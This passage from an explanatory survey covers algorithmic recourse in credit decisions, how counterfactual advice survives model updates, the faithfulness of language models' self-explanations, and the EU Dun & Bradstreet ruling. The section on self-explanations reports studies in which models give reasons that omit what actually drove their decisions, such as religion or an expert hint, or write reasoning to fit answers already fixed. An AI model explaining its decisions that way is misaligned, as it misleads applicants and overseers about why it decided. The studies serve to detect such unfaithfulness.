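$$P(\text{fails}) = \int_0^{\delta} \rho e^{-\rho l}\,dl = 1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

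Suppose people follow the advice and pass by an average of 5 points, with their margins exponentially distributed. If the pass mark then rises by 5 points, 1 − e⁻¹ of them, or 63 percent, would no longer pass. With an average margin of 20 points, that share would fall to 22 percent. Advice that requires little effort is therefore fragile, which the researchers see as a basic flaw in methods that minimise effort.

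Even much smaller changes can invalidate advice from neural networks. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained 100 new networks with different random seeds and another 100 with one training record left out. For one standard minimum-cost search on German Credit, 56 percent of the counterfactuals failed when the seed changed and 41 percent failed when one record was left out. On Taiwanese credit card data, the figures were 78 and 30 percent.

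They also found that, in such networks, a counterfactual's distance from the original input is a poor predictor of how often it fails. Across all the methods they tried, distance explained at most 17 percent of the variation in failure rate, and usually about 5 percent. A linear model has one boundary, so going further past it is always safer. A neural network might reject both people who use their cards heavily and people who never use them, so an applicant who goes far past the first boundary approaches the second.

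### Preparing for the worst nearby model

Upadhyay and colleagues proposed the first method designed to survive updates, ROAR (robust algorithmic recourse). It looks for advice that does well under the least favourable model in a set of possible ones:

$$x'' = \arg\min_{x'' \in \mathcal{A}} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x''), 1\bigr) + \lambda\, c(x, x'')$$

The current model has weights w, and Δ is the set of changes to those weights under which the advice should still work. In the main experiments, the limit on these changes was 0.1, with features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The software alternates between finding the most harmful change and adjusting the advice so that it still works under that change.

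The required safety margin is easy to work out for a linear model. If each weight can move by at most α, the worst case for a profile x is

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \alpha} (w+\delta)^\top x = w^\top x - \alpha \sum_i |x_i|$$

If each weight can change by up to α = 0.1, advice that leads to the profile (1, −2, 1) has to clear the boundary by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.4. If the changes to all the weights can total at most 0.1, the worst update changes only the second weight, and the required margin is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. How much extra the person has to do therefore depends on how far the model is assumed to move.

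The table compares ROAR and the search of Wachter and colleagues on logistic regressions. "Worked" is the share of the advice that led to a favorable decision from the updated model.

| Update | Ordinary search, effort | Ordinary search, worked | ROAR, effort | ROAR, worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected German Credit data | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small-business loans from later years | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
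| Students at another school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |

On German Credit, following ROAR's advice took three times as much effort as following the ordinary search's. On the business loans it took slightly less, which shows only that the ordinary search had missed the easiest change. A third method found changes with an effort score of 1.50, and 16 percent of them still worked after the model changed. For neural networks, ROAR uses a linear approximation from LIME. On German Credit, 22 percent of its advice for a network didn't work even on the original model. Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra effort, but at 95 percent confidence one of its terms is 1.2 times the greatest distance between any two people, so the limit rules out very little.

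Some of ROAR's extra effort may come from an imperfect search. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the optimal recommendation for linear models and logistic regressions when the total change in the weights is limited. It minimizes the loss under the worst model plus λ times the effort, by solving two simple problems per feature, one for each direction in which that feature's weight could move. With a limit of 0.1 on the weight changes and λ = 0.1, ROAR's result was 22 percent above the minimum on German Credit and 63 percent above it on business loans. The paper states its optimality theorem for a family of ways to measure the change, but the proof assumes that the worst update alters a single weight. That holds when the limit applies to the sum of the changes, as in these experiments, but not when it applies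 to, say, the sum of their squares.

### Testing the surroundings of the new profile

Another group of methods doesn't model the update at all. They check whether the current model is confident and steady around the recommended profile, on the assumption that retraining is less likely to move the boundary there. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, describe the test that a method called RobX uses. It makes many slightly altered copies of the profile, records the probability of approval for each one, and requires that

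$$\text{mean}\bigl[f(x' + \varepsilon)\bigr] - \text{standard deviation}\bigl[f(x' + \varepsilon)\bigr] \ge \tau$$

where ε is a small random change and τ is a threshold. A profile near the boundary might have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives 0.40. One further inside might have 0.80 and 0.05, which gives 0.75. If τ is 0.74, the first fails, and RobX moves it towards a real approved person whose profile passes.

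Black and colleagues' method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for the profile with the largest value of

$$\int_0^1 \sigma(t x')\, dt$$

Here σ is the predicted probability of approval, and t moves from an all-zero profile to x′. A large value means that the probability rises early and stays high instead of jumping just before the end. The supporting theorem covers only updates that retrain the network's last layer, and it limits how far the model's slopes can change, not how often advice fails. In tests, though, the method also greatly reduced failures with fully retrained networks. After a change of seed, failures on German Credit fell from 56 to 7 percent, while the average distance a person had to move rose from 1.33 to 3.40. On home equity loans, failures fell from 43 percent to zero, while the distance grew sevenfold.

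### Sampling possible updates

A lender can also train or simulate a number of possible future models and require most of them to approve the new profile. BetaRCE, one of the methods that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested, then calculates a lower limit for the share of all such models that would approve. If all n sampled models approve and every share was equally plausible beforehand, the 95 percent limit is

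$$0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

For the 32 models tested, the limit is 0.91, just above the required 0.9. If one model returns a refusal, the limit falls to about 0.86 and the search has to continue.

Another method, APΔS, makes random changes to the network's weights within a fixed radius. To be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99.5 percent of such networks would approve, it needs about 1,378 approvals in a row, because 0.995¹³⁷⁸ is about 0.001. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a simpler requirement, a minimum average probability of approval across a group of models, and finds that raising this minimum moves the advice further from the boundary.

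These guarantees hold only if the real update resembles the sampled ones. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the radius for APΔS by giving a network ten small updates and measuring how far its weights moved. On breast cancer data, the radius was less than 0.008. When they measured it on models retrained from different starting weights, the radius was over 0.6, and APΔS found no advice for anyone they tried. Networks can make similar predictions with very different weights, so a distance between weights may describe ordinary retraining poorly.

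### One test for all the methods

Each method's inventors had chosen the updates they tested it on, so Kostrzewa and Zięba applied eight kinds of update to the same networks, including new seeds, resampled data, wrong labels, different architectures and small random changes to the weights. They made 25 versions of each kind for every network. The table gives the share of all requests for which a method gave advice that worked both before and after the update. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

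| Method | Home equity loans, worked | Home equity loans, distance | Breast cancer, worked | Breast cancer, distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| Nearest approved person | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| ROAR (worst case) | 86% | 0.48 | 95% | 1.23 |
| RNCE (worst case) | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
| RobX (stability test) | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |
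| BetaRCE (sampled models) | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| APΔS (sampled weights) | 94% | 0.36 | 53% | 0.69 |

About half of the ordinary search's advice on the loans still worked after the model changed, as one would expect of profiles on the decision boundary. Yet even the most disruptive kind of update changed only about 5 percent of predictions on average. An update can look minor in a lender's accuracy report and still undo half of the lender's advice, because the advice puts people where predictions are most likely to change.

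On the loan data, the most reliable methods recommended about twice as much change as the ordinary search. APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off on the loan data, but on the breast cancer data its advice still worked after 94 percent of the small random changes to the weights and only 11 percent of the changes of seed. The radius was about six times larger for the loan data than for the breast cancer data, probably because the loan data set is larger and its trial updates moved the weights further. RNCE guarantees its advice only against changes of up to 0.005 in each weight. Its advice also held up under full retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, not to the guarantee.

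RobX is the safest choice on these results, though distance understates what people would have to do. The comparison did not check whether anyone could make the changes or how long they would take. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods and counted how many features each one changed. On a credit data set with 20 features, ROAR changed all 20 on average, so it must have changed sex and age group, which the benchmark lists as impossible to change. In the benchmark's test of a neural network on the corrected German Credit data, advice also survived less often than the original papers might suggest, at 68 percent for ROAR and 42 percent for APΔS. A newer method, LARR, kept all of its advice valid, but on COMPAS data it found no working advice for a neural network. Each test covered at most 50 people.

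### When following the advice changes the model

All of these methods treat model updates as independent of the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that the advice can cause an update. If many people act on the same advice and apply again, their new applications become part of the data the lender uses to train its next model.

Suppose 90 percent of borrowers with a utilisation score of 60 repay, and the lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 80 percent. It advises refused applicants to reach 60. Many do so by asking their card company for a higher limit, which lowers utilisation without making them any better able to repay, and only 60 percent of them do. If s is the share of people with this profile who got there by following the advice, the new model will learn a repayment rate of

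$$0.9(1-s) + 0.6s = 0.9 - 0.3s$$

Once s exceeds one third, the rate is below 80 percent and the new model refuses everyone with that profile, including both the people who followed the advice and those who had low utilisation all along.

König and colleagues call recourse performatively valid for a group of people if the best possible retrained model still approves every profile in the group that the old model approved:

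$$\hat L^{\text{new}}(x) \ge \hat L^{\text{old}}(x)$$

Both terms are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The condition must hold for any mix of old applicants and people who followed the advice. It provably holds if knowing what advice someone followed would not help to predict the outcome once the lender knows that person's new features. In the example, knowing this would help a great deal, because 60 percent of people who followed the advice repay, compared with 90 percent of the others.

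### Acting on causes and acting on predictors

One of the two ways to break this condition is to recommend changing something that merely indicates the outcome. König and colleagues use the example of a company that screens software engineers. A master's degree makes people better engineers, whereas frequent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is mostly a sign that they already are. Tools can generate such activity automatically, so if the company recommends it, the next model will give it no weight.

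Advice can also fail when it recommends a real cause to people whom the model selected using an indicator. In a second example, 55 percent of applicants with a degree are qualified, against 45 percent of those without one. Qualification also depends on a hidden trait called autonomy. Among applicants without a degree, the company can tell exactly who is qualified from their GitHub activity, so it rejects only the unqualified ones and advises them to get a degree. The degree helps, but only 18 percent of them become qualified because they have low autonomy. Once they make up 20 percent of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with their new profile, including people who had degrees from the start.

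Advice to act only on causes is still safe if the hidden influences are drawn again at random before the second application, like the weather on the day of an assessment. It is also safe if the person's features give the same information about those influences before and after the change, as in linear models with additive noise. The proofs also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome, which is doubtful for a credit file.

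The difference between two kinds of causal advice comes down to what they make likely. Both choose the cheapest action a, but one requires a high probability of approval and the other a high probability that the person will actually be qualified:

$$P\bigl(\text{approved} \mid x, do(a)\bigr) \ge t \qquad \text{or} \qquad P\bigl(\text{qualified} \mid x, do(a)\bigr) \ge t$$

König and colleagues compared these with ordinary counterfactuals in five simulations and a model of college grades. After they retrained the models on data that included people who had followed the advice, acceptance rates in the college example fell by nearly 80 percent for ordinary counterfactuals and for advice aimed at approval. Acceptance rates for advice aimed at qualification didn't fall in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made the indicator easier to change than the cause, so a drop this large is possible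 but not necessarily typical.

They advise against standard counterfactuals and recommend only actions that improve a person's qualification. This seems right in principle but requires causal knowledge that lenders seldom have. Advice that names only a feature, such as "utilisation", is also too vague, since paying off a balance and raising a limit both lower it. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender usually has one way of changing a feature in mind, while people may find others. Advice that names the action, such as "repay £2,000 of card debt", would at least rule out raising the limit.

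### Whether the lender should keep its word

Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues propose a more direct solution, which is that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. Anyone who made the recommended changes would get the loan, even if the model had since changed. Rawal and colleagues also consider it critical that lenders can honour the recourse they issue, both for the applicants' sake and for the lenders' own credibility.

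The case for a promise is that the applicant relied on the lender's statement and could not have foreseen the update, while the lender chose when to update the model. Keeping the promise is technically easy, because the lender can store the old scorecard and use it to score the applicant's new file. A promise would also give lenders a reason to issue advice that stays valid when the model changes.

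The main objection is that the new model may be right. In the earlier lending example, a loan at 8 percent interest to someone with a 10 percent chance of defaulting earned the lender an expected 1.2 for every 100 lent. If better data put that chance at 15 percent, the lender would expect to lose 2.2 (0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 60 = −2.2). The borrower could be worse off too, since a default may hurt them more than a second refusal. A promise based on a feature that predicts repayment but doesn't affect it, such as a card limit, would be especially costly, because the lender would have to approve people who had raised their limits but were no more likely to repay than before.

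A workable promise also needs more detail than a typical counterfactual contains. The applicant might pay down the cards but lose their job in the meantime, so the lender would have to say what else must stay the same. Barocas and colleagues note that advice usually leaves this out, and that people may then change something they didn't know mattered. They also point out that a lender could approve the loan but at a much higher interest rate. Two people with identical files would get different decisions if only one held a promise, though banks already do something similar when they hold a mortgage offer open for a fixed period.

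Lenders might respond to a strict duty by giving advice that is harder to follow, or none at all. A reasonable compromise seems to be a promise to honor the advice for a stated period, provided the rest of the applicant's file doesn't get worse. The period should be long enough for the applicant to carry out the advice. This would limit the lender's losses, and applicants would know how long they could rely on the advice. A lender that won't make this promise can still test its outstanding advice on each new model before using the model, count the cases that would now fail, and warn those applicants before they spend another six months paying down their cards.

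## Explanations a language model writes of its own decisions

A lender can also give a credit file to a language model, a neural network that writes text one token at a time, and ask for a decision with reasons. The reply might recommend refusing the loan because 85 percent card utilisation suggests financial strain. Researchers call this stated reasoning a self-explanation. It reads like a loan officer's note and requires no explanation software, but it may have little to do with how the model reached the decision.

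### Computation, reasoning text and justification

A self-explanation could be about any of three targets:

- **The computation** is the arithmetic inside the network that turned the file into the word "refuse".
- **The reasoning text**, or chain of thought, is what the model writes before it answers. The answer depends on this text, but it also depends directly on the file.
- **The justification** is what the model writes afterwards, in reply to the question "why?". It comes too late to have affected the decision.

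Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that a model produces its justification in a further computation that starts from the finished answer. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. The study gave small language models multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. On 2,116 questions, the sentence raised the share of answers that picked that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Yet three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

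In practice, too, reasoning text can come after the decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained simple classifiers on two models' activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifiers predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether it would call an outside tool. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted final answers in a similar way, then altered the activations to push models towards wrong answers. The models wrote reasoning to match. Some of it started from false premises, some had true premises that didn't support the answer, and a considerable share had false premises that didn't support the answer either. Some reasoning text may still affect the decision. In the tool study, the classifiers became much less accurate while the models were reasoning, which could mean that some decisions were still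 open.

A persuasive explanation is weak evidence of how a language model reached its decision, because the model would probably have written a persuasive one however it decided. Developers train language models to produce plausible text, and almost any refused applicant's file contains a plausible reason for refusal. If the applicant's name had changed the decision, the model could still have cited the 85 percent utilisation. The lender can test whether the name affected the decision by changing it in the file and rerunning the model.

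### Changing an input that the text leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the most direct test. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of an application, one that promotes the attribute and one that plays it down.
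3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether either text cites the attribute as a reason.

Let D⁺ be the set of applications that the model approves only in the first version, D⁻ the set it approves only in the second, and n the number of applications. The effect of the attribute on the approval rate is

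$$\Delta = \frac{|D^+| - |D^-|}{n}$$

The researchers report an "unverbalized bias" if this effect is statistically significant and the texts cite the attribute in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans to members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair, it described a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Two other models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and five of the seven favoured women by roughly 2 points.

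The religion result also shows why a single flip proves little. An effect of 3.7 points on 2,500 applications is a difference of about 93 between D⁺ and D⁻. The reported p-value of about one in a million implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other, so randomness or incidental wording probably caused many of them. The test can show that a model's explanations leave out religion across many applications, but an applicant who wanted to know whether religion affected their own refusal would need to have their file rerun many times.

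To test the method, the researchers gave one model hidden instructions to favour certain attributes, and the method found 85 percent of these planted biases. When they repeated the loan test five times on another model, gender appeared in every run and English proficiency in four. The main weakness is the rewriting, which can change more than the intended attribute. A quality check rejected 42 percent of the candidate attributes for this reason but may have missed others.

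An explanation may cite only factors that mattered and still leave out stronger ones. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY asked eight models to match each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors, and to name the three facts about the client, out of 18, that had influenced the choice most. They then replaced each fact with a very different value and counted how often the recommendation changed in three tries. In 57.6 percent of responses, at least one fact the model hadn't listed had more effect than the weakest fact it had listed.

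This is still far better than chance, since three facts picked at random would be the strongest three only once in 816 attempts. Noise probably accounts for some of the failures, because the highest of 15 scores, each based on three tries, tends to be too high. A second measure kept one fact and hid the other 17. On that measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger fact in 76 percent of responses without reasoning and in 40 percent at its highest reasoning setting.

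### Predicting other decisions from the explanation

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict what the model will do with a slightly different file. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much it helps. A predictor, which was itself a language model, saw a case, the tested model's decision and a second case. It predicted the second decision once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

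$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the predictor's accuracy. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent.

The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets, including heart disease, breast cancer and income. Except in some moral dilemmas, the second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, which avoids the impossible profiles found in many other tests. With five predictors, the average gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men, citing a principle of not intervening. But when the sexes were swapped,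 it chose to swerve into the men.

Randomness in the tested models explains only part of the shortfall. If a model gives its most common answer to a case 90 percent of the time, no predictor can be right about that case more than 90 percent of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness limited the possible gain to 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for another, but both had actual gains of about 35 percent.

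These gains may be weaker evidence about self-explanation than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, the predictors did almost as well. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for the Gemma 3 family. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But across the families, about nine tenths of the gain was available from another model's explanation of the same answer.

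The predictors were also models rather than loan applicants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test that included human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Advice on what to change is harder to get right. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) had models write counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the models often proposed changes that were larger than necessary or too small to alter the decision. An applicant should therefore not trust a model's statement that repaying £2,000 would be enough unless the lender has run the model on the altered file.

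### Comparing the reasons with measurements inside the model

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, tried to check stated reasons against the computation itself. For models that sort news articles and legal documents into categories, their method has four steps:

1. Another language model lists the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons, such as "business".
2. For each concept, the researchers average the model's activations over texts that contain it and subtract the average over texts that don't. The result is a direction that represents the concept.
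3. They gradually remove this direction from the activations while the model processes the text, and measure the effect on the probability of its answer.
4. They calculate the share of the p listed concepts that had a real effect:

$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\bigl[I(c_i) > 0\bigr]$$

I(cᵢ) is the measured importance of concept i, or zero if that importance isn't statistically significant. The bold 1 counts the concepts with positive importance. For correctly sorted news articles, the average score was 55 percent for the smallest of three Gemma models, 96 percent for the middle one and 74 percent for the largest.

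They also tested questions that need an intermediate step, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. When the models answered correctly, the intermediate name in their explanation (here Ingmar Bergman) was detected in their activations only 48 to 69 percent of the time. The models may have used shortcuts, or the method for reading activations may have missed the name.

The score covers only the concepts an explanation names, so leaving out religion would not lower it. Changing inputs is a better test for omissions. Removing a direction can also disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the concept. Eftekharizadeh found a direction that identified almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and altering it had a clear effect on the later explanation. But altering a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. Without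 this comparison, the result would have looked like good evidence that the explanation drew on the real cause.

A hiring study gives stronger evidence, because it measured the effect on the decisions themselves. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found differences of up to 12 percent in interview rates by race and gender, but no sign of them in the models' written reasoning. Editing the directions for race and gender inside the models reduced the differences to below 2.5 percent in every test, and usually below 1 percent. The models otherwise worked about as well as before.

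Tools that only read activations have done less well. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave three of them to a model that had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The model predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. One of the tools describes activations in plain English. Its descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

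### Training a model to explain itself

Developers can also train for accurate explanations directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), first appeared in November 2025 and covers three tasks:

- In feature description, the model has to describe which texts activate a given direction inside a network. The correct answers were labels that other software had written automatically.
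- In activation patching, it has to predict how an output would change if activations from another text replaced some of the original ones. The correct answers came from making the replacement.
- In input ablation, it has to predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "The answer is B". The correct answers came from deleting the hint and running the model again.

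The researchers trained a copy of the target model on each task and compared it with a different model trained on the same examples. They kept the target unchanged, so strictly speaking the trained copy explains the model as it was before this training.

| Task | Copy of the target | Different model | Untrained target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature description (judge's score out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
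| Activation patching (exactly right) | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Input ablation (exactly right) | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The target was Llama-3.1-8B in the first row and Qwen3-8B in the other two. In each row, the "different model" was whichever of the two was not the target. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings.

Some of the apparent errors in the first row did not come from the explainer. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge, another language model, had scored zero. They attributed 43.5 percent to poor labels, 11 percent to the judge and 18 percent to features too rare to describe well, which left about 27 percent as plain mistakes by the explainer. One poor label mentioned technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described phrases of contrast such as "rather than". The review suggests that 76 is too low, but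 it covered only the zeros. A high score could also be wrong if the explainer had learned to repeat the labelling software's mistakes.

Input ablation, the task closest to explaining a decision, doesn't have this problem because its correct answers come from actually rerunning the model. But a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by simply answering the question itself. The copy's advantage may therefore come from giving the same answers as Qwen rather than from insight into why Qwen gave them.

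Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained models to predict whether edits to a real prompt would change a target model's behaviour, and a different model trained on the same data did as well as the target. The training carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often false and misled strong ones.

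*Self-Interpretability* (2025) had more success in a simpler setting. It trained GPT-4o to give particular weights to five attributes when making choices, such as ceiling height when choosing a flat, and then asked the model for the weights. The weights it reported correlated with those implied by its choices, and training on accurate reports improved the match. The paper leaves open whether this involves introspection.

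### Repeated samples and reworded requests

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so running it twice on the same file can produce different decisions as well as different reasons. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about health care to 19 model configurations, ten times each. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 percent of runs.

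If a model approves a certain loan application in 70 percent of runs, two runs reach the same decision only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. Every refusal will include reasons, but the applicant can't learn from them that most runs would have approved the loan. To measure the consistency of the reasons, a lender should compare only runs with the same decision. Always choosing the most probable token makes the output more repeatable, but like a fixed random seed, it hides how close the decision was.

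The wording of a request can also change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of test questions when the questions were rephrased. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), loan decisions and credit risk ratings depended partly on how the request was phrased, even when the applicant's details stayed the same.

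Researchers seem to have measured this more often for decisions than for written reasons. One exception is *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), in which models decided whether two database records described the same thing. Their counterfactual explanations of a single prediction often disagreed when the prompt format changed. Pawar and colleagues compared ways of asking for the top three factors in the advisor task. Average instability was 0.93 when the models chose their own words and 0.24 when they had to pick from a fixed list. Part of that gap is probably due to the models using different names for the same factor. Pawar and colleagues chose the fixed list for their main tests, but they warn that a model can name the same factors every time while its decisions depend on something else.

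### When the provider changes the model

Most lenders would rent a language model from a provider and reach it by name over the internet. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied what happens to audit results in this situation. Models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026. By then, the providers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the study. The fourth still had the same name, but the extra money it gave to graduates of elite universities had fallen to about four fifths of the original amount. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and gave less than they had promised in both cases Facchini could check.

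A model's behavior can change a lot between versions, even within one product line. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes. Each made the model significantly harsher or more lenient in marking essays, and the direction varied among models from the same provider.

Both studies measured decisions, not written reasons. But after a silent change, nobody can test the explanations a lender has already stored, because changing an input, predicting a new decision and measuring activations all require the model that made the decision. If the applicant complains and the lender gets different reasons from the model with the same name, the cause could be the new version, random sampling or an inaccurate first explanation, and the lender can't tell which by running the file again.

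A lender has to collect some evidence at the time of the decision. It can store the exact prompt, the settings, any version number the provider supplies, and the results of several reruns and of a few altered files. It can also send a fixed set of test files to the model every day. If an update changes 5 percent of decisions, 50 test files have a 92 percent chance of including at least one whose decision changes (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), provided the model otherwise answers consistently. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends blocking an update until it passes such tests, but this works only if the old version is still available. A lender that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep the exact weights and test an old explanation years later.

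## What law and practice require in high-stakes decisions

European and US rules both entitle applicants refused credit to reasons that match what the system did. They differ on which result an explanation must cover, how detailed it must be and when the lender must give it. They offer very little guidance on what to do when accurate explanations conflict. A lender that stores its model, settings and test results for every decision may be doing more than any law requires.

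### A refusal over ten euros a month

The leading European judgment on such explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything further.

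An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce it, although the agency had given CK nothing further. She went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list was:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
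- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value
- scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

With the inputs behind those other scores, CK could have tested the formula on cases besides her own. The list would also have revealed a lot about the formula. An additive scorecard with three features and four bands for each has only 1 + 3 × (4 − 1) = 10 independent numbers, so ten suitably varied cases are enough to reconstruct it. Such a list makes a good check because it shows how the formula works, and a company would want to keep it secret for the same reason.

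The Austrian court had reason to want a check because it saw clear signs that what the agency had told CK was untrue. According to the information she received, including a score, her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her as a bad risk for €10 a month.

Suppose an agency rates a customer 90, 80 and 10 out of 100 on three factors, and 50 is a pass. With equal weights the score is 60, a pass. With weights of 10, 10 and 80 percent it is 9 + 8 + 8 = 25, a fail. If the agency used the second formula but supplied the first for the explanation, a Shapley value could be exact for the first formula and still explain a score that nobody used. Faithfulness tests would not reveal the problem if the agency gave the tester the first formula too.

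### The procedure "actually applied"

On February 27, 2025, the Court held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it produced for them. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and how. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complex. The Court's main reason is that people who don't understand why a system decided against them can't effectively contest the decision.

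The Court considered two possible reasons for the mismatch between CK's results. If the agency had never sent her the profile it made for the phone company, she could demand it, because data that a company generates about someone are also that person's data. If the results came from different calculations, the agency had to explain the difference and describe the procedure that produced the result actually used, since an accurate explanation of another calculation would not be enough.

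Accuracy is therefore a duty, but the Court gave CK no direct way to check it and did not adopt the expert's list. It held that handing over only a complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough. This is plainly right for a neural network but less convincing for a scorecard, where the table of points is both the formula and about the clearest explanation anyone could offer. A company could presumably send the table with a plain summary.

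If a company believes that the full information would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access in trade-secret cases, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, points out that consumers still can't demand the weights directly. In a disputed case, the person may get a short explanation while an official gets a version that can be verified. This seems reasonable if the official has the skills and time to rerun a model.

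The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to give someone a simple explanation of how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The blog post presents this as part of what the law requires, but the judgment only permits it. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes it as more or less a counterfactual explanation.

The suggestion does not specify which different result an explanation should describe. For the applicant with 110 points, "ten more points on utilisation would have given you 120" and "40 more points would have got you the loan" both describe a variation and a different result, but only the second explains the refusal. Both statements are about the past, so neither is a promise about results under a later scorecard.

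It can also be unclear who has to explain what. According to SmarterArticles, the Court held in an earlier case about the German credit bureau Schufa that a score can count as the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. CK's claim was against the agency that scored her, which could explain its score fully and still be unable to say where the phone company had set its cut-off.

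### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer genuinely considers the file before refusing the loan, the applicant may have no claim under this right. Two newer laws apply more broadly.

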